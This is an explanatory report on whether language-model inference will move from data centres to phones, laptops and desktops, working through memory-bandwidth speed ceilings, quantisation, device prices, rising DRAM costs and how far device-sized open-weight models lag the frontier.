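# Will language models move from data centres to local devices? Testing the claim, and the split between a remote planner and a local executor

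## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Large language models are the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar services. A company trains a model on a very large body of text, which sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up the model. It then runs the trained model to answer people's requests, which is called inference. Most inference today takes place in data centres. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of models small enough for a laptop, starts from the observation that frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given date, handle most requests on centralised machines. The consulting firm Deloitte forecast much the same for 2026, with phones and PCs doing only light jobs such as summarising an email.

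Some researchers, and most companies that make chips and computers, expect a good part of this work to move onto hardware that users own, such as phones, laptops, desktops and home servers. A local model runs on that hardware, while a hosted model runs in a data centre and answers over the network. An open-weight model such as Alibaba's Qwen3 can be either, because anyone may download its weights. One person can run it on a laptop while another pays a company to run it on a server. In a popular version of the forecast, a large hosted model plans each task and a smaller local model carries out the steps.

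### One request, from question to answer

When a user types a 300-word question into a chat window, the software splits it into about 400 tokens, the units that models read and write and that companies use to set prices. A token is about three quarters of an English word. The tokens go to a data centre, which sends back an answer. Ben Thompson observes in *Thin Is In*, a February 2026 Stratechery essay, that the user's device hardly matters here, because the cheapest Android phone receives the same answer as an expensive PC.

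In the data centre the request passes through two stages. During prefill the chip processes all 400 input tokens together, which takes so much arithmetic that computing speed is the limit. Prefill produces the first token of the answer and the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that saves the chip from processing the question again. Decode then produces the rest of the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. According to *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026), every decode step loads the model's weights and the cache from memory. Each step involves little arithmetic but a lot of loading, so decode speed is limited by memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a chip can read from memory in a second. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*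 that the gap between computing speed and memory bandwidth is widening. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing speed of NVIDIA's chips rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

Mixtral 8x7B, an older open-weight model with 47 billion weights (also called parameters), is a simple example. It is a mixture of experts, which means each token passes through only a few of its sub-networks and uses about 12.9 billion parameters. At 16 bits per weight, the whole model takes up about 94 gigabytes. Quantisation, which stores the weights in fewer bits at some loss of accuracy, reduces this to about 24 gigabytes at 4 bits, small enough for a single graphics card. Decode has to read only the active parameters, which take up about 6.5 gigabytes per token at 4 bits. *From Minions to OpenJarvis*, by Saad-Falcon and Narayan, puts memory bandwidth at around 500 gigabytes a second on Apple's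 chips and 4,800 to 8,000 on data-centre chips. Dividing bandwidth by the gigabytes read per token gives a ceiling of about 77 tokens a second on the Apple machine and between about 740 and 1,240 in the data centre. These ceilings leave out the bandwidth needed to read the cache.

No reader needs 740 tokens a second, so data centres use the surplus by batching, which means serving many requests at once on one chip. With sixteen requests in a batch, one reading of the weights produces sixteen tokens, one for each user. The saving is limited because every request needs its own cache, and with long inputs the cache can grow larger than the weights, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Batching also depends on a steady supply of requests. Utilisation is the share of time for which a machine does useful work, and a laptop that runs a model for one hour a day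 reaches about 4 per cent. Data centres often also run prefill and decode on separate machines. A personal computer often has to run both on the same hardware, according to *HyPAIC* (2026), a design for a personal machine that could run very large models.

### Three forecasts that often travel together

People who predict that AI will "move to the device" may mean any of three things. The device claim is that users' own machines will answer most requests. The split claim is that a remote planner with a local executor will become the usual arrangement. Both are models. The planner breaks a task into steps and decides what happens next, and the executor reads the files, calls the tools and writes the text or code. The capacity claim is that data centres will therefore need less hardware than they otherwise would.

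Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, combined the device claim and the capacity claim in an interview reported in January in *'The Biggest Threat Is...'* (Mukesh, 2026). He said the biggest threat to a data centre was intelligence packed onto a chip in the user's device, but conceded that nobody had yet shipped a model good enough. By June he was on stage with Intel's chief executive, promoting a mixture of local and hosted inference. Intel's account of the event, *Computex 2026* (2026), covers that conversation and then the launch of a new data-centre processor.

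Devices could answer most requests with routing alone, without a planner. Routing software sends each whole request to either a small model on the device or a large one in the data centre, according to the request's expected difficulty. For example, a request to shorten an email stays on the laptop, while a hard structural engineering question goes to the data centre.

The split could also become normal while devices answer almost no questions by themselves. In Minions, a protocol from the same Stanford group, a hosted model breaks a question about a long document into small subtasks. The local model works through pieces of the document in parallel, and the hosted model combines the results. The laptop processes much of the text, but every question still passes through the data centre at the start and the end.

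The data-centre capacity needed depends on the total amount of inference as well as on where it runs. If devices took over 60 per cent of the work while the total tripled, data centres would have 20 per cent more to do. Saad-Falcon and Narayan expect something similar. They think usage is growing faster than data centres can absorb, and that local models free data centres for harder requests. Demand for data-centre hardware could also fall without any shift to devices. Deloitte allows that new techniques might one day let better models run on cheaper chips in fewer buildings. In that case, idle servers would be poor evidence that work had moved to local devices.

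### Most of what?

The word "most" in the device claim can refer to requests, tokens or money, and the choice can reverse the answer.

The gap between requests and tokens comes from agents, systems in which a model works through a long task on its own, calling tools and reading the results. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight frontier models on 500 real software problems, four times each. On average, a task used 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single-turn reasoning question. If one request in a thousand is a task of this kind and the rest are such chats, the task uses 55 per cent of all tokens. At one in a hundred, it uses 92 per cent. Devices could then answer every chat, and so 99 per cent of requests, while processing 8 per cent of the tokens. These ratios are near the upper end for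 agents, because fixing bugs in large code bases takes far more tokens than a task like sorting a calendar.

The ratios are so large because an agent works in rounds, and the agent in this experiment sent the model the entire history every round. If each of 50 rounds adds 2,000 tokens of file contents, tool output and replies, the history ends at 100,000 tokens, but the model has taken in about 2.5 million in total. Bai and colleagues found that input tokens made up most of the cost, even where the provider stored and reused repeated input.

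Tokens are also a poor measure of work because a less capable model can use more of them. On the same tasks, Kimi K2, an open-weight model, used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than OpenAI's GPT-5 and solved fewer problems. In the runs that used the most tokens, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. A weak executor on a laptop could therefore raise local devices' share of tokens without doing a larger share of the work.

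Measuring by spending gives a different result again, because a frontier model costs much more per token than a small one. Suppose a hosted planner handles 5 per cent of a task's tokens at 30 times the executor's cost per token. The planner then accounts for about 61 per cent of the spending. Local tokens may also be missing from the accounts. Thompson puts "free" in quotation marks when he applies it to local inference, since users pay for their own electricity and have bought the machine. Income from hosted services could therefore keep growing while a large share of tokens moved to devices.

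Published results already mix these measures. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that some local model could answer 88.7 per cent of the requests they tested, all of them single-turn. Intel reports a cut of up to 70 per cent in tokens sent to hosted models. The first figure counts requests and the second counts tokens, so neither can confirm the other.

### Who expects what

The Stanford group, which works under the name Hazy Research, describes its position as "hybrid by design, local by default". Hosted models would plan, advise and take the hardest requests, and local models would do the rest. The capability lag of open-weight models is the time they take to reach a score that a frontier model has already reached. Saad-Falcon and Narayan put it at 6 to 12 months on most personal-assistant tasks, and they acknowledge that hosted models still lead in coding and in work inside a web browser.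 The shift to local models would help the group's reputation and its software framework, OpenJarvis. However, two of the study's co-authors work at Together AI, which sells hosted inference and could lose business from the shift.

Device and chip makers want much the same arrangement. Intel's *Solving the Agentic AI Trilemma* (2026) assigns file access, data processing and content generation to the PC, and keeps hosted models for advanced reasoning and for fetching outside data. Its test paired the hosted model GLM-5 with a quantised Qwen model running on a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory. Mitchell (2026), in *AI's future is being split between device and cloud*, says the motive is that PC makers need to give people a reason to upgrade. He thinks the technical case is real, but that many of the companies' claims give too little detail on prices and benchmarks. Intel also sells data-centre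 processors, so it would earn something either way. Apple's interest is a little different, because it builds the choice between device and data centre into its operating system, and whoever makes that choice influences which company's model is used.

Those who expect inference to stay central argue from scale. Thompson argues that data centres have the best chips and the most memory, and that millions of users can share the cost. He thinks that to compete, local inference would need smaller models that are good enough, better handling of long inputs and much more memory, which is now scarce and expensive. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, goes further and describes intelligence as a utility in remarks reported in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*: "people buy it from us on a meter". Pete Warden, who makes speech software that runs on devices and so has the opposite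 interest, told Lorica (2026), in *Why AI Wants to Be Local*, that large companies do not promote local models because it is very hard to make money from them. If he is right, low use of local models today partly reflects a lack of marketing and is weak evidence of how good they are.

### Mainframes and power stations

Both camps appeal to history. Saad-Falcon and colleagues point to the move from mainframes, the room-sized computers that many users shared, to personal computers. Computing per watt doubled about every year and a half between 1946 and 2009. On their account, work moved to PCs once those machines could meet their users' needs on the power available, even though they had not overtaken mainframes. Applied to language models, this would mean that a local model only has to be good enough for what its owner asks, even if it doesn't match the frontier. Thompson tells the same history,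 but to him today's chat window, which sends typed text to a distant computer and waits, looks like a return of the mainframe terminal.

Electricity generation moved in the opposite direction, from individual factories to central utilities. In 1909 American factories generated on site the power for 64 per cent of their electric motor capacity. Ten years later they bought the power for 57 per cent of it from utilities, whose steam turbines produced electricity more cheaply the bigger they were, provided that enough customers kept them busy. The technology writer Nicholas Carr charted this change in *Power shift*, a post on his blog Rough Type, and added, "IT's next." He later made the argument in a book, *The Big Switch*. The Publishers Weekly review of the book describes a future in which people stop relying on their own hard drives and the personal computer becomes a portal to machines elsewhere.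 By this analogy, a laptop that runs its own model is like a factory that generates its own power.

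## Working out which models a device can run, and how fast

For a laptop to run a language model usefully, the model has to fit into its memory and generate text at a bearable speed. Two short calculations, using only the model's parameter count and the device's specification sheet, are mostly enough to check both conditions.

### Memory and speed on paper

The memory needed for a model's weights, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per weight, divided by the eight bits in a byte. A dense model with 27 billion parameters, which uses every weight for every token, needs 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Real files are slightly larger because makers usually keep some weights at higher precision.

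The key-value cache takes up memory in addition to the model's weights, and it grows with every token the model reads or writes. Llama 3.1 8B, a dense open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer. At 16 bits per number, that is about 131 kilobytes per token. A 400-token question needs about 52 megabytes of cache, but a 100,000-token history needs 13 gigabytes, more than three times the size of the model's weights at 4 bits.

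A model's maximum speed in tokens per second is the device's memory bandwidth divided by the gigabytes of active weights read per token. The previous section applied this rule to Mixtral, and Tom's Hardware's *The rise of local agentic computing faces a brutal reality* (2026) gives the same one. Apple's M4 Max chip reads 546 gigabytes a second, so the 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits generates at most about 40 tokens a second for one user. That is plenty for chat, since someone who reads 300 words a minute reads about 7 tokens a second. At that speed, an agent would need more than four minutes to write 10,000 tokens of code.

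Cache reads lower this ceiling as the conversation history grows. Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits could write at most 136 tokens a second on the M4 Max at the start of a conversation. With 100,000 tokens of history, the chip reads 17 gigabytes per token instead of 4, and the ceiling falls to about 32 tokens a second.

Speculative decoding can exceed the ceiling because a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass over its weights. *P/D-Device* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a Huawei study of phones and tablets, gives an example with five drafted tokens and a 60 per cent acceptance rate. The large model then gets three tokens from one pass, though drafting also takes time.

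### Ceilings and measured speeds

NVIDIA's DGX Spark is a small desktop machine with 128 gigabytes of unified memory, which the processor and the graphics chip share. NVIDIA lists its memory bandwidth as 273 gigabytes a second. The machine can hold gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI that has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, the whole model takes up about 58.5 gigabytes, but the chip reads only about 2.55 gigabytes per token, so the bandwidth limits it to about 107 tokens a second. *NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Mac Studio vs RTX-4080* (2025) reports a measured speed of 41 tokens a second.

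LMSYS (2025), a research group that develops software for running models, tested smaller models on the Spark and NVIDIA's RTX 5090 graphics card. Llama 3.1 8B generated 20.5 tokens a second on the Spark. The ceiling at 16 bits per parameter would be 17 tokens a second, so the test must have used fewer bits. The table assumes 8 bits for this model and 4 for the 70-billion-parameter model in Tom's Hardware's report on AMD's Strix Halo chip.

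| Model | Device | Weights in memory | Read per token | Ceiling, tokens/s | Measured, tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 70 billion | Strix Halo | 35 GB | 35 GB | 7 | low single digits |
| Llama 3.1 8B, dense | DGX Spark | 8 GB | 8 GB | 34 | 20.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, mixture of experts | DGX Spark | 58.5 GB | 2.6 GB | 107 | 41 |
| gpt-oss-20b, mixture of experts | DGX Spark | 11 GB | 1.8 GB | 152 | 49.7 |
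| gpt-oss-20b, mixture of experts | RTX 5090 | 11 GB | 1.8 GB | about 1,000 | 205 |

Llama reached about 60 per cent of its ceiling, and the mixture-of-experts models reached 21 to 38 per cent. The mixture-of-experts models probably fell further short because reading their active weights takes so little time that other work, such as arithmetic, cache reads and software overhead, takes up most of each step. Better software can recover some of the lost speed. NVIDIA reports that changes to llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, made mixture-of-experts models 35 per cent faster on the Spark on average. The measurements in the table date from the autumn of 2025, when the Spark was new.

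The speed calculation only applies if the model fits in the device's memory. NVIDIA's RTX 4080 graphics card has far more bandwidth than the Spark but only 16 gigabytes of memory. When the same tester ran gpt-oss-120b on it, the PC's ordinary processor did 78 per cent of the work, and the speed dropped to about 12 tokens a second.

Phones are much more limited. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on an iPhone 16 Pro, a 2024 phone with 8 gigabytes of memory and 60 gigabytes a second of bandwidth. At 4 bits the model takes 2 gigabytes, so bandwidth limits it to 30 tokens a second, or one every 33 milliseconds. This is consistent with Jin and colleagues' figure of tens of milliseconds per token for phone-class devices. The iPhone averaged 36.8 seconds per query, 10.5 times as long as the M4 Max's 3.5 seconds. The M4 Max has 9.1 times the bandwidth, which explains most of the difference.

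Some of the study's other phone figures are hard to reconcile with the memory calculation. The study reports a run at 16 bits, whose weights alone would fill the phone's 8 gigabytes of memory. It also puts the limit for such a phone at 14 billion active parameters. At 4 bits, a dense model of that size would leave one gigabyte for the operating system, the apps and the cache, so 4 billion parameters is a more realistic size.

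### What fewer bits cost

Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran eight open-weight models at 16, 8 and 4 bits on three sets of reasoning questions. Going from 16 to 4 bits cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5, and each halving of precision lowered accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, Qwen3-14B scored 54.5 per cent at 16 bits, 52 at 8 and 49 at 4.

The paper recommends choosing the largest model that fits after heavy quantisation. In its example, Qwen3-14B at 4 bits, which takes 7 gigabytes, beat Qwen3-4B at 16 bits, which takes 8, by 49 per cent to 48.5 on 10,000 questions. That margin is too small to prove much. The better argument for the advice is that the smaller model would also lose accuracy if it were quantised to save memory.

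A buyer would do better to expect a small loss of accuracy, as the Stanford tests found with a range of models, although NVIDIA says its own 4-bit format saves about 40 per cent of memory "while maintaining accuracy". The loss may grow over a long agent task, where one wrong step can spoil the steps that follow. The tests used single questions, so they did not measure this.

### Why long inputs are harder

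Arithmetic speed limits how fast a model reads its input (prefill), and data-centre chips do arithmetic much faster than local devices. Jin and colleagues found that a device needs more than 10 seconds to read an 8,000-token input, while a data centre needs less than one. For inputs of tens of thousands of tokens, the wait on a device grows to tens of seconds, even with models of a few billion parameters. The two then generate output at almost the same speed, because the device serves one user while the data centre divides its speed among many.

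No simple calculation predicts prefill speed as reliably as the two above, because chips fall far short of their advertised arithmetic speeds. Each input token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per active weight. For gpt-oss-120b and 100,000 tokens, that comes to about a million billion operations, which would take the DGX Spark about one second at the speed NVIDIA advertises. At its measured prefill speed of 1,159 tokens a second, it takes 86 seconds. The advertised figure applies to 4-bit arithmetic under ideal conditions, so only measured prefill speeds are worth using.

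Agents make this worse because they reread their history. The previous section's 50-round agent took in 2.5 million tokens, and the Spark would need 36 minutes just to read them if it processed them all afresh. If the software kept the cache between rounds, the Spark would read each of the 100,000 tokens in the final history once, which would take about a minute and a half. That works only while the cache stays in memory and the agent leaves the earlier part of its history unchanged. Phones often can't keep the cache in memory. According to Jin and colleagues, they have too little memory to keep even the model loaded, so they load it when an app needs it.

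Saad-Falcon and colleagues also ran the same models on a Mac Studio desktop with an M4 Max chip and on a server with eight NVIDIA H100 data-centre chips. On agent tasks, such as working in a command-line terminal, accuracy was about the same, but the Mac took 10 to 11 times as long. The listed times look too short for whole agent tasks, at only two or three seconds on the server for terminal work, so the ratio is more reliable than the times themselves.

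Huawei's remedy is to share the work of processing the input with a data centre. The device sends the input to a hosted model, which quickly returns the first token and about twenty more. The device shows these at a steady pace while it finishes its own prefill, then generates the rest. The data centre also sends a small file that marks the most important sentences, so the device has less to process. It doesn't send the cache itself, which often runs to gigabytes and would take too long to transfer. In the team's tests, this method cut the wait for the first token by at least 60 per cent. The design strips out names and phone numbers first, but the rest of the user's text still leaves the device, which removes one of the main reasons for running a model locally.

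### Heat and battery

A phone has no fan, so its chip has to slow down when it gets hot. The iPhone in the Stanford tests drew 9.5 watts while it ran Qwen3-4B at 4 bits, and each query used about 350 joules. Its battery holds roughly 14 watt-hours, or 50,000 joules. With nothing else running, that is enough for about 140 such queries, or an hour and a half of continuous use. A few questions a day would use little of the battery, but a background agent would drain it before midday.

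Laptops have fans and bigger batteries, but their chips can draw far more power. The Mac Studio drew about 300 watts on agent tasks. At that rate, a 100 watt-hour battery, about the largest that laptops carry, would last 20 minutes, and a thin laptop could not shed the heat. Saad-Falcon and Narayan put the power budget of local devices at tens of watts. A laptop on battery will therefore run the same model more slowly than a desktop with the same chip, and heavy local work suits machines that stay plugged in.

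### The devices on sale in late 2026

The table lists the main kinds of device. The last column shows bandwidth divided by memory, which is the maximum speed at which a dense model that fills the memory could generate text.

| Class | Example | Memory | Bandwidth | Price | Dense model filling the memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | iPhone 16 Pro | 8 GB | 60 GB/s | $999 at launch in 2024 | 7.5 tokens/s |
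| Ordinary laptop | many models | 8 or 16 GB | up to about 128 GB/s | from about $700 | 8 tokens/s at 16 GB |
| Gaming graphics card | RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | under $2,500 in 2025, without the PC | 56 tokens/s |
| 128 GB desktop | NVIDIA DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | $4,699 | 2 tokens/s |
| 128 GB desktop | AMD Ryzen AI Halo | 128 GB | 256 GB/s | $3,999 | 2 tokens/s |
| 128 GB desktop | Mac Studio, M4 Max | 128 GB | 546 GB/s | varies; Apple cut high-memory options in May | 4 tokens/s |
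| 128 GB laptop | NVIDIA RTX Spark | up to 128 GB | – | $2,599 to about $6,000 | – |

*NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Laptop Benchmarks* (Chiappetta, 2026) gives the RTX Spark's starting price, and *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* (Ackerman, 2026) gives the upper figure and the memory sizes for ordinary laptops. The graphics card's price comes from Epoch AI, a research group. The bandwidth of an ordinary laptop follows from its memory connection, which is typically half as wide as the one on AMD's Strix Halo, the chip inside the Ryzen AI Halo. AMD's figure of 256 gigabytes a second is theoretical, and Tom's Hardware reports that independent testers measured about 212.

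Makers have been adding memory faster than bandwidth. AMD's follow-up to Strix Halo, code-named Gorgon Halo, raises the limit from 128 to 192 gigabytes but keeps the same memory connection. AMD says it can run a model with 300 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, such a model takes 150 gigabytes, so it fits, but a dense one would generate fewer than two tokens a second.

### What happened to memory prices

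The shortage reached PC buyers in late 2025. Framework, a small maker of repairable laptops, stopped selling separate memory modules that November and then raised the price of at least one of its systems every month, according to Ars Technica's *DIY PC maker Framework has needed monthly price hikes* (2026).

The price of DRAM, the working memory in phones, computers and servers, then rose sharply. The market researcher TrendForce recorded a rise of 90 to 95 per cent in contract prices, which large buyers pay, in the first quarter of 2026. It forecast further rises of 58 to 63 per cent in the second quarter, 13 to 18 per cent in the third (TechNews, *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂*, 2026) and 10 to 15 per cent in the fourth (Evertiq, *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens*, 2026). Compounded, these rises would put contract prices at the end of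 2026 at about four times their level a year earlier, though three of the four figures are forecasts.

Data centres are the main cause of rising memory prices. Their AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which takes up silicon wafers that could be used for ordinary DRAM and earns its makers much higher margins. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will make up 47 per cent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027. Building data centres is therefore raising the price of the devices that might run models locally instead.

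In February NVIDIA raised the price of the DGX Spark from $3,999 to $4,699 and gave memory supply as the reason (*2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement*, 2026). In June Apple raised one MacBook Pro from $1,699 to $1,999 and its budget laptop, the MacBook Neo, from $599 to $699 (Oreskovic, *Even Apple supply chain maestro Tim Cook couldn’t dodge the memory chip*, 2026). Dell, HP, Lenovo and Asus raised prices or put less memory in their machines. Apple also stopped selling the Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes, the largest memory it had offered. HP told investors that memory's share of the cost of building a PC had risen in a single quarter from between 15 and 18 per cent to about 35 per cent.

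Forecasters disagree about how much prices will rise in 2027. TrendForce expects the quarterly increases to shrink through the year, to between 0 and 5 per cent in the second half, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). An industry consultant whose views the investment bank Jefferies circulated in June expected prices to rise a further 40 to 45 per cent in 2027. Neither expects prices to fall soon, and new memory factories will not reach volume production before late 2027.

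The Stanford study, which predates most of this, found that the memory of consumer AI hardware grew about 126-fold between 2012 and 2025. Saad-Falcon and colleagues expected still larger models to become practical on local machines, but warned that rising memory prices could slow this down. Their figure tracks the best hardware on sale, but most consumer laptops have 8 or 16 gigabytes, according to Ackerman, and higher-end gaming and creative machines have 32. On a 16-gigabyte laptop, the 27-billion-parameter model would leave 2.5 gigabytes for everything else, which is too little. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits fits easily and writes up to 32 tokens a second, and a 14-billion-parameter one writes up to 18.

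### Dense models or mixtures of experts

The Stanford group has given conflicting advice about which kind of model suits local machines. In the efficiency study, Saad-Falcon and colleagues recommend mixture-of-experts models for devices with plenty of memory. On the M4 Max, the mixture-of-experts model gpt-oss-120b had about twice the accuracy per watt (the share of correct answers divided by the average power draw) of the dense Qwen3-32B. In the retrospective of May 2026, Saad-Falcon and Narayan, the study's two lead authors, write that mixture-of-experts models waste resources when they serve one person, and that future local models should be dense with small active footprints.

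The two positions use different measures. Accuracy per watt ignores how much memory a model occupies, so it rates gpt-oss-120b highly, although the model stores 117 billion weights and reads only 5.1 billion of them, about 4 per cent, for each token. The retrospective counts the idle weights. In a data centre, a batch of requests uses many different experts, so the same memory serves many people at once. The efficiency study supports this. Raising the batch size on a data-centre chip from 1 to 64 increased accuracy per joule about 20-fold for gpt-oss-120b, but only 11- to 12-fold for two dense Qwen3 models.

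Mixtures of experts gain most from data centres, but dense models aren't necessarily better at home. Saad-Falcon and Narayan describe local machines as having abundant memory and scarce bandwidth, which suits a mixture of experts because it stores a lot and reads little. To write 20 tokens a second on the DGX Spark, a dense model has to stay under about 14 gigabytes. That leaves more than 110 gigabytes empty, which is no better for the owner than filling the memory with idle experts.

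The dense option becomes attractive if a dense model with a few billion weights can be as accurate as a mixture that reads the same number of weights per token. Current models are far from that. In the efficiency study, the dense Qwen3-4B answered 49.6 per cent of queries correctly on average, against 71.4 per cent for gpt-oss-120b. The two read similar amounts per token, but different companies trained them, so the models' design may explain only part of the gap. Saad-Falcon and Narayan are betting that developers who train specifically for local use can close the gap.

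For now, the best choice between a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model depends on the machine. An RTX 5090 can read its entire memory 56 times a second, so it runs the dense 27-billion-parameter model at up to 133 tokens a second and has little need for a mixture. The 128-gigabyte machines can read theirs only two to four times a second, so they need one, as does a 32-gigabyte laptop. On that laptop, Qwen3 30B-A3B, a mixture with about 3 billion active parameters, takes some 15 gigabytes at 4 bits and could generate up to 85 tokens a second, compared with 9 for the dense model. Neither model fits comfortably on a 16-gigabyte laptop, which is limited to dense models of 8 to 14 billion parameters.

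## Measuring how far device-sized models trail the best

A 27-billion-parameter model that runs at a bearable speed on a laptop is useful only if its answers are good enough. Analysts usually express the gap in capability between such models and the best ones as a lag in days or months. Commentators often confuse two different lags. The open-weight lag, between the frontier and the best downloadable model of any size, is now three to four months. The device lag, between the frontier and the best model that fits on one consumer machine, is at least six months and may be closer to a year.

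### How analysts compute a lag

The simplest way to measure the lag is to count back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available proprietary model had scored at least as high. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) uses this method. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 337 on the index he used, and its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier.

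By 3 December no open model had done better, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so release-day figures always understate it. Epoch AI avoids this by calculating the lag for every day in a period and averaging the results.

All the scores have to be on one scale, but testers move to harder benchmarks once most models score near 100 per cent, because the old ones no longer separate them. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index handles this with the method that Ho and colleagues describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They fit one number for each model's capability and another for each benchmark's difficulty. They assume that accuracy rises roughly in a straight line with capability, from zero where the benchmark is far too hard to 100 per cent where it is far too easy. Two models that never took the same test can then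 be compared, provided that other models' scores link the tests. Raschka used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently and builds its scale in a similar way.

The measured lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI refits its index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores. It treats an open model as level with an older frontier model if the open model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the refits. That generous rule gives a lag of four months. If the open model's best estimate has to be strictly higher than the frontier model's, the lag is six months.

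A model can be only a few months behind the best and still be much less capable. In June, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, put GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, 3.4 months behind, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached the same score of 51 on Artificial Analysis' main index that much earlier. By June, Claude Fable 5 had scored 60 on the same index.

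### Open-weight models of any size

Epoch AI found an average gap of four months for 1 January to 28 May 2026, up from three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The gap averaged 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points take nearly seven months, so the six-month gap under the stricter rule looks more accurate than the headline four. Epoch AI says its figure may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot practise on, and because the leading companies do not always release their strongest models.

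Raschka's figures for how far earlier open models lagged on release day range from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 175 for Amazon's Ergo, which came out on 1 December, with DeepSeek-R1 at 130. They show no steady trend in either direction, but other analysts think they see one.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era. In the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, open models took 8.5 months. In the current agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They conclude that the time halves with each era. But each new era reopens the gap, because a frontier company finds something that the others need time to work out.

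Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also finds that open models are catching up with closed ones. It uses data from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. Open models trail by about 4.4 months, but the length of task they can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Mozilla adds that the gap resets with every release cycle, so the rates may well not hold.

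Extrapolating the shrinking gap has already misled at least one forecaster. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Jamie Dborin measured the gap on an Artificial Analysis index and predicted that an open model would reach the frontier on that date. On that day, Raschka found a lag of 93 days.

None of these leading models fits on an ordinary device. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives the sizes of Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, two of the best open models of the spring, and Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B* gives the size of Alibaba's largest model. The table applies the earlier rules of thumb to these three models and two others. The last column is the ceiling that the DGX Spark's bandwidth would set if the machine could hold the model.

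| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights at 4 bits | 128 GB machines needed | Ceiling, tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 372 GB | 3 | 14 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 500 GB | 4 | 17 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 550 GB | 5 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 800 GB | 7 | 11 |
| Qwen3.8, largest version | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 1,200 GB | 10 | 6 |

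These open-weight models are all mixtures of experts, so their speed would be tolerable for chat in most cases, but they need too much memory to run on local devices. Kimi K2.6 would almost have filled the 512-gigabyte Mac Studio that Apple has stopped selling, leaving almost no room for the cache. The models are open in the sense that a company can run them on rented servers, and the open-weight lag mainly reflects competition between data centres.

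### The best model on one device

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated the device lag for a single gaming graphics card. Its researchers worked out the largest model such a card could hold, allowing 0.54 bytes per parameter for weights stored at about 4 bits, plus memory for an 8,000-token cache and a little for other software. That gave 28 billion parameters for NVIDIA's RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. They then picked the best open models under each limit, fitted one straight line to those models' scores over time and another to the frontier models' scores, and averaged the distance between the lines.

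| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | a composite that then included the next two | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning across many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | people's votes between pairs of answers | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI put the lag at 6 to 12 months and warned that it might be somewhat longer in real use, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. The LM Arena result fits this warning, since it showed the longest lag and is the only one of the four measures without a fixed set of questions to tune for. Small models were gaining faster than the frontier on LM Arena, at 125 points a year compared with 80.

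The size limit is generous too. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, can average 20,000 tokens of output. Epoch AI notes that the cache would then take 15 gigabytes instead of 6.6. On the RTX 5090, that leaves room for a model of about 25 billion parameters.

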